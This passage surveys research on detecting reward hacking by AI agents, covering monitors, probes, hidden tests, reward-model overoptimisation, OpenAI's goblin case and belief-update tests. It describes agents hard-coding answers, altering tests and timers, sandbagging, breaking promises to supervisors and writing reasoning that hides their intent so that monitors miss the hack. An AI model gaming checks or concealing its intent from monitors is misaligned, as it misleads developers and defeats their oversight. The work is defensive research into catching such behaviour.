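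Examples of gaming are hard to collect in bulk, so it would help if a monitor could learn to detect gaming from examples of other misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on up to 153,581 examples of safety violations and sycophancy, then tested it on specification gaming, which was not in the training data. The table gives the results for gaming in code.

| Training examples | Gaming missed | Honest work flagged | Recall minus false alarm rate |
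|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 35% | 16 points |
| Safety violations in code | 86% | 6% | 8 points |
| Sycophancy in question answering | 7% | 89% | 4 points |
| The full training set | 70% | 7% | 23 points |

The monitor in the second row had learned to detect safety violations. It missed none of them in the test code and flagged only 3% of the safe code, but it missed 86% of the gaming. The monitor in the third row caught nearly all of the gaming because it flagged nearly everything.

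Yang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training transfers poorly. The trained monitor in the last row still missed 70% of the gaming, but its false alarm rate fell from 35% to 7%, and it separated gamed from honest work slightly better than the untrained monitor did. A model with twice as many parameters showed the same pattern.

### Hack or poor engineering?

Real coding sessions are longer than these samples, and it is often less clear what went wrong in them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding conversations averaging 26 turns, of which 268 contain a reward hack and 249 are honest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the hacked conversations from a list of 54 kinds of hack, with instructions to look up real incidents and keep the hacks subtle. It also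 wrote honest conversations that take some effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers then labelled the conversations independently and accepted about 81% of them. They agreed fairly well on whether a conversation contained a hack, with a kappa of 0.78.

The "detection rate" that Deshpande and colleagues report is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for gamed and honest runs, rather than recall. When monitors judged one conversation at a time, the best, GPT-5.2, scored 45%. A monitor that flagged nothing in the full set would score about 33%, and one that flagged half the conversations at random would score about 50%.

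Claude Opus 4.5 scored low because it missed most of the gamed conversations, though it flagged no honest ones. If a monitor had no false alarms on the full set, a score of 45% would mean that it caught only about one hack in eight.

The monitors did better when they judged several conversations together. GPT-5.2 rose to 63%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 points when it saw ten at a time. Monitors were also better at naming the type of hack when most of the conversations in the group were honest, perhaps because they had more ordinary work to compare the hacks with. Macro F1 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from telling conversations apart better and how much from flagging more often. Either would raise the score of a monitor as cautious about flagging as Claude Opus 4.5.

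Deshpande and colleagues read 34 conversations for each monitor to find out why it missed hacks. The monitors often identified bad code but labelled it as poor engineering. A more explicit prompt did not change this. The monitors also tended to pass a run if the user had accepted the result or if the agent had disclosed its shortcut.

A monitor can mistake a hack for poor engineering because the same code can be either. In one TRACE conversation, the agent met the user's requirements by changing a timeout instead of making the program faster. A careless engineer might do the same. To call it a hack, the monitor has to work out what the user wanted and recognise that the agent satisfied only the wording of the request. Monitors were good at naming hacks that tampered with tests, but much worse at naming those that depended on context, such as hacks involving leaked information or misused tools.

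The engineers found some of these cases difficult too. They rejected more of the generated examples in subjective categories, such as code that games a complexity threshold. Some of the monitors' apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about what counts as gaming.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) had to make the same distinction in *EvilGenie*, which uses programming contest problems. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems, with most of the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. They counted hard-coding the expected answers, or changing the tests to make them easier to pass, as reward hacking. They put "heuristic" solutions in a separate category; a typical one solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, submitted heuristic solutions to about a fifth of the clearly specified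 problems, so its measured rate of gaming depends heavily on whether these count as gaming.

### Judges against held-out tests

Gabor and colleagues also compared two of the monitors described earlier. They held back up to ten tests per problem and asked language models to judge the final programs.

Across the three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed some misbehaviour. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed all of them because the tests for that problem covered the possible inputs poorly. Some hard-coded programs failed the visible tests, so a check limited to programs that pass those tests would have missed them.

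The language-model judges did better. Each judge read the problem and the submitted program. Gabor and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human reviews of 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. The table shows the results for three of the seven judges.

| Judge | Clear problems: hacks missed | Clear problems: false alarms | Ambiguous problems: hacks missed | Ambiguous problems: false alarms |
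|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A problem was ambiguous if its tests rejected some valid answers or were wrong. Only nine problems were ambiguous, but agents hacked them far more often than the others, perhaps because some were almost impossible to pass honestly. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge could not see the tests, so a program written to satisfy the faulty one looked like an honest mistake. This is the missing information that Xu's bound describes, so a better judge would not have helped. The two false alarms on ambiguous problems were programs that calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places that the tests required.

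These results rest on only 12 hacks among 308 submissions and, going by the breakdown by agent, only about four of those were on clear problems. A judge that missed half of all hacks would still catch all four one time in 16. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only submissions that an automated check had flagged or that GPT-5 had called heuristic. Gabor and colleagues assumed that the rest were honest, so a hack that every check overlooked counted as a correct pass for every judge.

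Contest programs are also short. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with language-model judges, and that in one benchmark such judges did much worse on changes to real software than on contest problems.

### Unprompted gaming in longer tasks

METR ran a similar test on longer software and research tasks. Its dataset, MALT, contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, including 103 runs in which an agent tried to get around or ignore a task's constraints without being prompted to. METR found these runs by investigating unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using some automated classification. Staff and contractors reviewed all 103 by hand, along with 1,014 honest runs.

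Each monitor read a transcript in chunks and gave it a score from 0 to 10. The best monitor, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, the best recall was 87%. For sandbagging, where most of the examples came from models instructed to underperform, the AUROC was 0.91 and recall was 78%.

METR chose a 5% false alarm rate because its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. Gabor and colleagues report that METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs when it evaluated GPT-5. A monitor with 87% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 16 of the 18 hacks and 39 of the 771 honest runs. Staff would have to read about 55 transcripts instead of 789, though most would be false alarms. The monitor METR used in that evaluation came close to these figures, with a miss rate of 16.7% and a false alarm rate of 4.6%.

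The monitors missed obvious hacks as well as subtle ones. In one run, an agent told to make a program faster altered the clock so that the scorer would record times a thousand times shorter. The agent explained what the change did in a code comment, but the monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the program without "mocking timers". Because the evidence was in plain view, this is what Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error. METR expects better prompts, fine-tuning and more capable monitors to reduce it. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models may already do better.

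The 87% figure could be too high for gaming in general, because a search for strange scores and suspicious words finds obvious hacks more easily than subtle ones. The measurements are also noisy because there are so few examples, and the AUROC for o4-mini could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89. METR says that strong performance on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

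### What the reasoning adds

METR's monitors detected reward hacking about as well with the agents' reasoning hidden as with it visible. The comparison is weak because few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning, but METR's explanation is plausible: an agent that hacks a coding task has to put the hack in its code. Hiding the reasoning made the monitors noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, which may leave no trace outside the reasoning.

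By contrast, on OpenAI's monitorability tests, which Guan and colleagues built, reading the reasoning was far more useful than reading the actions.

The suite has three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change affected the model's answer. In the second, the monitor has to determine how the model reached its answer. In the third, it has to determine whether the output has some property, such as being a hack of an impossible coding problem. The researchers design the tasks so that they can determine the correct labels without relying on the monitor.

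Reading a model's reasoning clearly helps a monitor in the first two kinds of test. A model that took an answer from a hint and a model that worked it out can both write "C", and a monitor that sees only the letter cannot distinguish them. METR's coding hacks were mostly visible in the actions, so reading the reasoning could add little. The two findings are compatible, because the value of reading the reasoning depends on how many cases can be detected from the actions alone.

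Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, measured how often hacks are visible in an agent's actions, using an existing dataset of agents working on command-line tasks. They used 1,095 hacks and 984 honest runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 77% of the hacks were visible in the actions, such as when one agent wrote the expected answer into the output file. The other 251 hacks (23%) looked like ordinary work, and a monitor that read only the actions missed them. When the same monitor could also read the reasoning, it caught about 96% of these 251 hacks, with a false alarm rate of 8.4%.

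A monitor's overall accuracy doesn't show how much the monitor depends on the agent being candid. Shiromani and Richter retested the same runs with every action unchanged but with reasoning that no longer revealed the agent's intent. They used a random sample of 150 to estimate the effect on all hacks.

| | Share of hacks | Caught with original reasoning | Caught when reasoning hid the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
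| Visible in the actions | 77% | 100% | 92% |
| Visible only in the reasoning | 23% | 96% | 4% |
| All hacks | 100% | 98% | 73% |

At 73% recall, the monitor still caught nearly all of the hacks that were visible in the actions but almost none of the others. From the 73% alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that it had got somewhat worse at catching every kind of hack. The original 98% is also misleading, because a reader can't tell from it that about a quarter of the hacks can be caught only if the model writes down its intentions. Shiromani and Richter recommend that developers report accuracy separately for the hacks that only the reasoning reveals.

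This group made up between 9.7% and 43.7% of the hacks, depending on the monitor and threshold used to define it, and recall dropped by at least 82 points in every case. Among hacks in which the agent left out part of the work, 34% were visible only in the reasoning, compared with 9% of those in which it tampered with something. This fits what Deshpande and colleagues found, since missing work is easy to mistake for poor engineering.

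Telling the monitor to be suspicious, to ignore the agent's account or to check that account against the agent's actions barely helped. The account accurately described what the agent had done and was misleading only about why. Giving the monitor a correct solution to compare with the agent's work raised recall to 48%, which suggests that outside evidence helps more than closer reading of the same transcript.

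Agents did not produce this failure on their own. Shiromani and Richter told three agents to cheat on 27 tasks, and their monitor caught all 127 of the resulting hacks, most of which were visible in the agents' actions. At the threshold that caught every hack, the monitor also flagged 8% of honest runs from two of the agents and 26% from the third. A stricter threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest runs would have missed four hacks. A language model labelled these runs by comparing the agents' work with reference solutions, and no person checked the labels. Training could make the failure more common, as OpenAI found when it penalised a model for reasoning that its monitor flagged.

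### Probes and the source of their labels

A probe uses activations instead of text, so it might still work when the written reasoning is misleading. The probe that Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao described in March 2026 is harder to assess than the monitors above because of where its labels came from.

Its training labels recorded only whether the activations came from the hacking or the ordinary copy of the model. Such labels are easy to produce because nobody has to inspect individual responses. But the two copies may differ in tone, length or vocabulary as well as in how often they hack, and a classifier could learn any of these differences. An honest answer from the hacking copy would also be labelled as hacking.

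The test labels were GPT-4o's judgements, which can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are hacks and GPT-4o recognises 80 of them, with no false alarms. A perfect probe would flag all 100, and the test would count 20 of those flags as errors. A probe that flagged only the 80 would get a perfect score. The test can therefore show that a probe reproduces GPT-4o's judgements earlier or with less compute, but not that it detects hacks GPT-4o would miss.

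Shiromani and Richter applied a probe to the monitor instead of the model being monitored. They used open models as monitors because commercial ones do not expose their activations. When the monitored model's reasoning hid its intent, the larger monitor's verdicts separated hacks from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.69, while a probe on its activations reached 0.98. Their control experiment could not rule out other explanations for this gap, so they warn against concluding that the monitor recognised the hacks and failed to report them.

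With a smaller model, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 on the full transcripts but only 0.78 on the actions alone. Much of its advantage therefore came from the altered reasoning. It may have learned to recognise the style of that reasoning, in which case it could do much worse on reasoning that agents wrote themselves.

### Exploits that nobody has labelled

These datasets include only hacks that someone thought of or that a check detected. Yang and colleagues wrote the temptations themselves, Deshpande and colleagues worked from a list of 54 types, and METR searched for signs that it already associated with cheating. Any exploit that these methods missed isn't counted as a hack, so failing to flag it can't lower a monitor's measured recall.

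The effect could be large. Suppose agents produce 150 hacks, and the researchers' search finds 100 of them. A monitor catches 87 of those 100 but only 10 of the 50 that the search missed, because the monitor and the search rely on similar signs. Its measured recall would be 87%, but its true recall would be about 65%. Adding more transcripts would make the 87% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true recall.

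Researchers can simulate an unknown exploit by leaving a known one out of the monitor's training or instructions. Monitors have done poorly in these tests. A monitor that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on other misbehaviour missed 70% of the gaming in code, and Kezendirane's monitor missed all 25 examples of an exploit that its instructions did not name. These tests still use exploits that the researchers recognised well enough to label, and exploits that nobody has recognised may be harder to detect.

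Impossible tasks avoid part of the problem because they expose any successful hack, even one that uses a new method. However, they do not label failed hacks, and agents may behave differently on them than on ordinary tasks. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 hard-coded answers to four of their nine ambiguous problems, but it hacked almost none of the impossible contest problems in a separate benchmark. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. If so, testing a monitor on impossible problems would include few examples of a hack that GPT-5 often used on ambiguous ones.

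## Detecting divergence when there is no visible exploit

Tests on labelled runs assume that a careful enough reader could tell whether each run was gamed. But proxy divergence sometimes can't be seen in any single run, so developers need evidence from outside individual transcripts to detect it.

### How optimising a reward model backfires

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a model against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to rate the results at every stage would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined what counted as a good response. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and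 tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. The larger n is, the further the chosen responses are from what the model typically writes. Gao and colleagues measured this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and they called its square root d. The gold score then followed a simple curve:

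gold score = d(α − βd)

A score of 0 is the starting model's average. The coefficient α determines how fast the gold score initially rises, and β determines how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2.

| d | Responses to choose from (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
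| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The proxy's score rises with each row of the table. At d = 4, the chosen responses are no better than random ones, but the proxy scores them higher than the much better responses at d = 2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2, so the last row is an extrapolation.

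The starting model wrote all these responses in the ordinary way, so a search for exploits would find nothing. Part of the problem is selection on error. If a proxy's score is true quality plus random error, the top-scoring response will tend to have an error in its favor as well as high quality. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average in quality. This effect makes the proxy exaggerate progress, but it would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues saw a fall, so there must also have been another cause, such as larger errors among extreme responses.

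Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(α − β ln d), and the gold score took much more KL divergence to rise and then fall than it did with best-of-n, so a safe limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, a common safeguard. In their experiments it had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without it, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

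### What later work has changed

The 2022 experiments showed that more preference data helped, but they did not give a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The reasoning starts with picking the best of m candidates whose quality follows a normal distribution. The expected gain is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations, which grows very slowly with m. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, so it cannot support a larger gain than picking the best of 2M. Limiting the divergence to K separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two caps applies.

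Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score each time. With noiseless labels, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, far more than formulas in which the gain grows with M or √M. For the smallest proxy, it barely beat a formula based on log M (99.2% against 99.0%), so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support this exact formula. If the law holds, 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, and a developer should let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

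Training a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others that found the same rise and fall with these methods. They also cite evidence that combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain responses pessimistically, reduces the damage. In their own experiments, they reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and they used a model rather than a person as the gold standard.

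These laws describe the shape of the curve, but a developer who sees only the proxy's score cannot tell which side of the peak a model is on, because the score rises on both sides.

### How OpenAI noticed the goblins

The creature metaphors in ChatGPT's answers, which began with a reward for a "nerdy" personality, are a real case of this kind of drift. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clue came from users who complained, after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The habit had not lowered an evaluation score or caused a spike in a training metric. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

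The numbers jumped again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke them down by personality. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

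The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt, and fine-tuning on the models' own outputs reinforced the pattern. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed its frequent goblin mentions as soon as they began testing it in Codex.

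This quirk was harmless, and its symptom was unusually easy to count. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, overconfidence could spread in the same way, but counting any single word would not reveal it.

### Comparing the proxy with a costlier measure

The most direct check is to measure something closer to the goal and see whether it agrees with the proxy. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests use the same features together, the way a real user would. The written specification requires these combinations, and for every task a reference program passes both sets of tests. *SpecBench* measures divergence as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

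One agent's SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and each piece worked alone. But a query that joined two tables and then grouped the rows by a column from the second table failed, because the grouping code couldn't access that column. The agent hadn't cheated, but it had fixed the failures that the visible tests caught without building the shared structure that a working database needs.

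The same subtraction also exposes deliberate gaming. On another task, an agent submitted a "compiler" that was a table of stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept whichever program scored higher on the visible tests.

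Gaps grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length predicts the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21). Neither letting agents search for longer nor showing them tests of combined features reliably closed the gap. With those tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

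Those mixed results suggest that agents sometimes lacked the necessary skill, not just the right incentive. Kezendirane objects to counting the whole gap as hacking. This matters less for divergence, since the visible score overstates the program's quality whatever the cause. It matters a great deal for the remedy, because penalizing gaming will not teach an agent how to build a compiler. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a small gap does not prove a program correct. The hidden tests are a finite sample too, and Gabor and colleagues' held-out tests passed some programs that handled only part of a problem.

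For writing and conversation, the costlier measure is usually human opinion. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained models to write summaries that a fixed language-model judge would score highly, and collected human ratings at ten points during training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and people's fell from 0.84 to 0.61. An alarm based on the size of that drop, which requires paying for human ratings throughout training, went off at the fourth checkpoint. Across their experiments, the alarm typically came three checkpoints before people began to prefer the alternative over the trained model's output.

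### Changing the features that an evaluator may overvalue

A falling correlation between a judge's scores and human judgments shows that the two have diverged, but it doesn't show what the model has learned to exploit. Akter and colleagues try to find this out with an Evaluator Stress Test. The idea is that if a high score depends on bullet points, removing them should lower the score even though the meaning stays the same.

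The test has three steps:

1. Rewrite a response five times with a different format but the same content and nearly the same length, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. The average drop in the judge's score is the format sensitivity.
2. Rewrite it five more times with the same format but altered content, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information. The average drop is the content sensitivity.
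3. Divide the format sensitivity by the sum of the two, and flag the response if the result is above a threshold, which Akter and colleagues set at 0.6.

Suppose a summary scores 8.0. The reformatted versions average 6.8 and the altered versions 7.6, so the sensitivities are 1.2 and 0.4. The ratio is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, and the test flags the summary. If the two drops were swapped, the ratio would be 0.25 and the summary would pass.

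The second step is the weak one because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a fair judge should hardly change its score, and a small drop is hard to interpret. The altered version can even score higher. In one of Akter and colleagues' examples, the format sensitivity is 0.31 and the content sensitivity is −0.12, which gives a ratio of about 1.6 on a scale that is supposed to end at 1.

Akter and colleagues combined this stress test with the correlation alarm and a check for invalid reasoning, and tested the system on 1,200 human-labelled examples. They report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall overall. Those figures are identical to the best of their eight pairings of task and judge, so the 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall they report elsewhere for the full system are probably closer to its typical performance. Removing the stress test lowered F1 from 0.734 to 0.694, so much of the system's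 performance came from the other two parts.

The test missed most faults unrelated to format. Alone, it caught 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of invented citations. The correlation alarm caught between 67% and 71% of these, because people marked them down and the judge did not. The test's false alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3% when the reformatted versions failed an automatic check that their meaning was unchanged. All of these results are for judges that stay fixed throughout training.

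A developer has to suspect a feature before testing the effect of changing it. OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without "goblin" was an informal version of this test, and it was possible only because a researcher had already picked the word. One way to find suspect features more systematically, described on OpenAI's alignment blog, is to search for a written rubric whose verdicts match a reward model's. People can then check the rubric for criteria they never intended.

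### Measuring how little reasoning earns the reward

Some shortcuts leave the answer and the written reasoning looking normal. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) look for these shortcuts by measuring effort, assuming that a shortcut is easier than the task. They cut off a model's chain of thought at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record how often the answer earns the reward. They then plot reward against the share of the reasoning the model was allowed to use, and take the area under the curve.

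If a model earns no reward until the last fifth of its reasoning and always earns it after that, the area is 0.2. A model that relies on a leaked answer might earn the reward 90% of the time wherever its reasoning stops, for an area of 0.9, because most of that reasoning contributed nothing. Wang and colleagues flag a response if its area is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

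To test the method, the researchers trained small models on mathematics and coding problems with planted loopholes. One loophole put the correct answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. Another made the checker accept any negative number. The researchers labelled a response as a hack if it earned the reward only when the loophole was present. With leaked answers in mathematics, the effort measure reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In coding, the effort measure scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

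The measure can also help find unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues planted leaked answers in about a quarter of the training problems, split the model's responses into two groups by effort, and asked a language model how the groups differed. It identified the ID numbers, but not when they grouped the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead.

There are several ways for this to fail:

- One model stopped writing any reasoning once it had learned to hack, so there was nothing to cut.
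- On multiple-choice questions and some puzzles, a model can guess early without any loophole.
- A model that keeps writing after it has settled on an answer looks like a hacker, even if it solved the problem honestly.
- If the model was already hacking before training, the baseline is too high and the test misses hacks.

The measure would also miss a shortcut that takes as much reasoning as the task. A monitor that reads text may catch some of these shortcuts, because Wang and colleagues found that models wrote the shortcut down when it needed several steps of calculation. Wang and colleagues did not try penalising high scores during training, and they expect that this would teach models to hack in ways the measure misses.

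### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that optimizes for helping the user and one that optimizes for a high grade will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, so reading or testing under those conditions can't tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what the model believes the grader rewards.

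One test uses two copies of a model, each fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents describe how a model behaves, so the copies have no described behavior to imitate. Both copies then write code for ordinary tasks. If comprehensions are more common in the first copy's code, the model is favoring the grader's preference over the users'.

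The two preferences have to conflict. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about only one party's preferences at a time, and the models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that started using comprehensions might therefore have been trying to please its users.

The method was checked on models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they learned to alter the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was larger in the cheating versions than in the originals, at 86 percentage points compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b and 15 compared with 2 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader tendency to follow the grader.

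A second experiment used a more important conflict than coding style, in which the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Højmark and colleagues took an early and a late checkpoint from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The documents for the other copy described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task.

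| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluator who tested the late checkpoint only when it believed the grader valued honesty would have seen it keep its promise nine times out of ten.

The method has failed in one case. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to put users first, but on three of four sets of tasks the method measured a slight preference for the grader. They attribute this to the original model's leanings and weak training. The model had moved towards users, but the absolute result was still wrong. A zero or small shift is also hard to interpret, because the new belief may not have taken hold. The documents needed many revisions before they worked, and models often failed to recall the new beliefs in more complicated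 tasks. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. Applying the full set of style comparisons to one checkpoint also required 36 fine-tuned copies.

### What the detectors need that the proxy lacked

Each method works by bringing in information that the proxy's score does not contain, and each is blind where that information runs out.

| Detector | What the developer must supply | What it can miss |
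|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests or human ratings | A measure closer to the goal | Faults outside the tests, or too slight for raters to mark down |
| Evaluator stress test | A suspicion about what the evaluator overvalues | Features that nobody suspects |
| Reasoning-effort test | An honest baseline and a task that needs reasoning | Shortcuts that take as much reasoning as the task |
| Contrastive belief updates | Copies to fine-tune and beliefs that they will adopt | Drift that does not depend on beliefs about a grader |

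All four methods would probably have missed the goblins at first. A rater who saw one answer with a "little goblin" in it might well have liked it. A stress test for bullet points and headings would not have caught the creatures, and checking how early a model reaches the correct answer would not have helped, because a playful metaphor has no correct answer. A model can also pick up a verbal habit from its training data without any idea of what a grader rewards. Changing its beliefs about the grader would not change that habit. The stress test would have worked once someone thought to remove the creatures, but by then OpenAI could just count them.

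## Experiments that train models against a monitor

In nearly all the tests described so far, the monitor judged finished work. When a developer acts on a monitor's verdicts during training, those verdicts affect what the model learns. Gaming that the monitor misses can then become dominant, as in the earlier example with exploits A and B.

The mildest response to a flag is to observe, which means that staff read the flagged runs and repair the training environment but do not use the flags in the training calculation. A developer can also filter, by discarding flagged runs so that the model learns nothing from them, or penalise, by reducing the reward for each flagged run.

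### What a flag does to the training signal

Many developers train a model by having it attempt the same problem several times and comparing the attempts. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a coding problem gives a reward of 3.5 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs but fails them. Of a model's five attempts, one is an honest solution, two game the tests, and two are honest failures. The monitor flags one of the gamed attempts, and the penalty for a flag is 3.

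| Attempt | Advantage if the developer observes | If the developer filters | If the developer penalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +1.2 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| Gamed, not flagged | +1.2 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| Gamed, flagged | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Honest failure (each) | −1.8 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

If the developer only observes, both gamed attempts become more likely until somebody fixes the tests. Filtering or penalising the flagged attempt stops it from becoming more likely, but either one also increases the reinforcement for the gaming that the monitor missed, by exactly as much as for honest work.

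Penalising a flagged attempt trains the model to avoid whatever distinguished it from other attempts. That could be the gaming itself or only the feature by which the monitor recognised the gaming. Most of the experiments below test which of the two a model learns to avoid.

### Observing a stronger model

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's account of the agent that skipped its tests, contains the best-known experiments on both observing and penalising misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, while it trained on coding tasks. They gave GPT-4o a simple prompt to look for signs that the agent had got around the tests.

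To measure recall, the researchers used the two exploits that had spread to nearly every training environment. In one, the agent ended the program before all the tests had run, and in the other it skipped tests. A plain text search finds both once someone knows to look for them, so the researchers could label runs without relying on the monitor.

| What GPT-4o could read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
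|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, final output and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The reported precision is too low because correct flags on any other exploit count as false alarms. The difference in recall is large for such simple exploits. GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model it watched, but recognising a written plan to get around the tests takes less skill than spotting the workaround in the code. In one run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the check instead. Even GPT-4o-mini, which was weaker still, caught some of the gaming.

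The monitor flagged the skipped tests before staff noticed them, and the early exits at about the same time. It also found rarer exploits that worked on only one problem, such as recovering a reference solution from files that somebody had forgotten to delete. Baker and colleagues say they came across few hacks that the monitor missed, but they had not searched systematically. The 95% therefore applies to two exploits that people already knew about.

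Observation can also influence training indirectly. OpenAI used the flags to decide which bugs to patch, so the model could keep learning to exploit bugs that the monitor never flagged. Baker and colleagues had seen no sign of this effect, but they list it as an open problem. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares training with and without a blocker on known hacks. This comparison has a similar limit, because it cannot measure hacks that nobody has listed.

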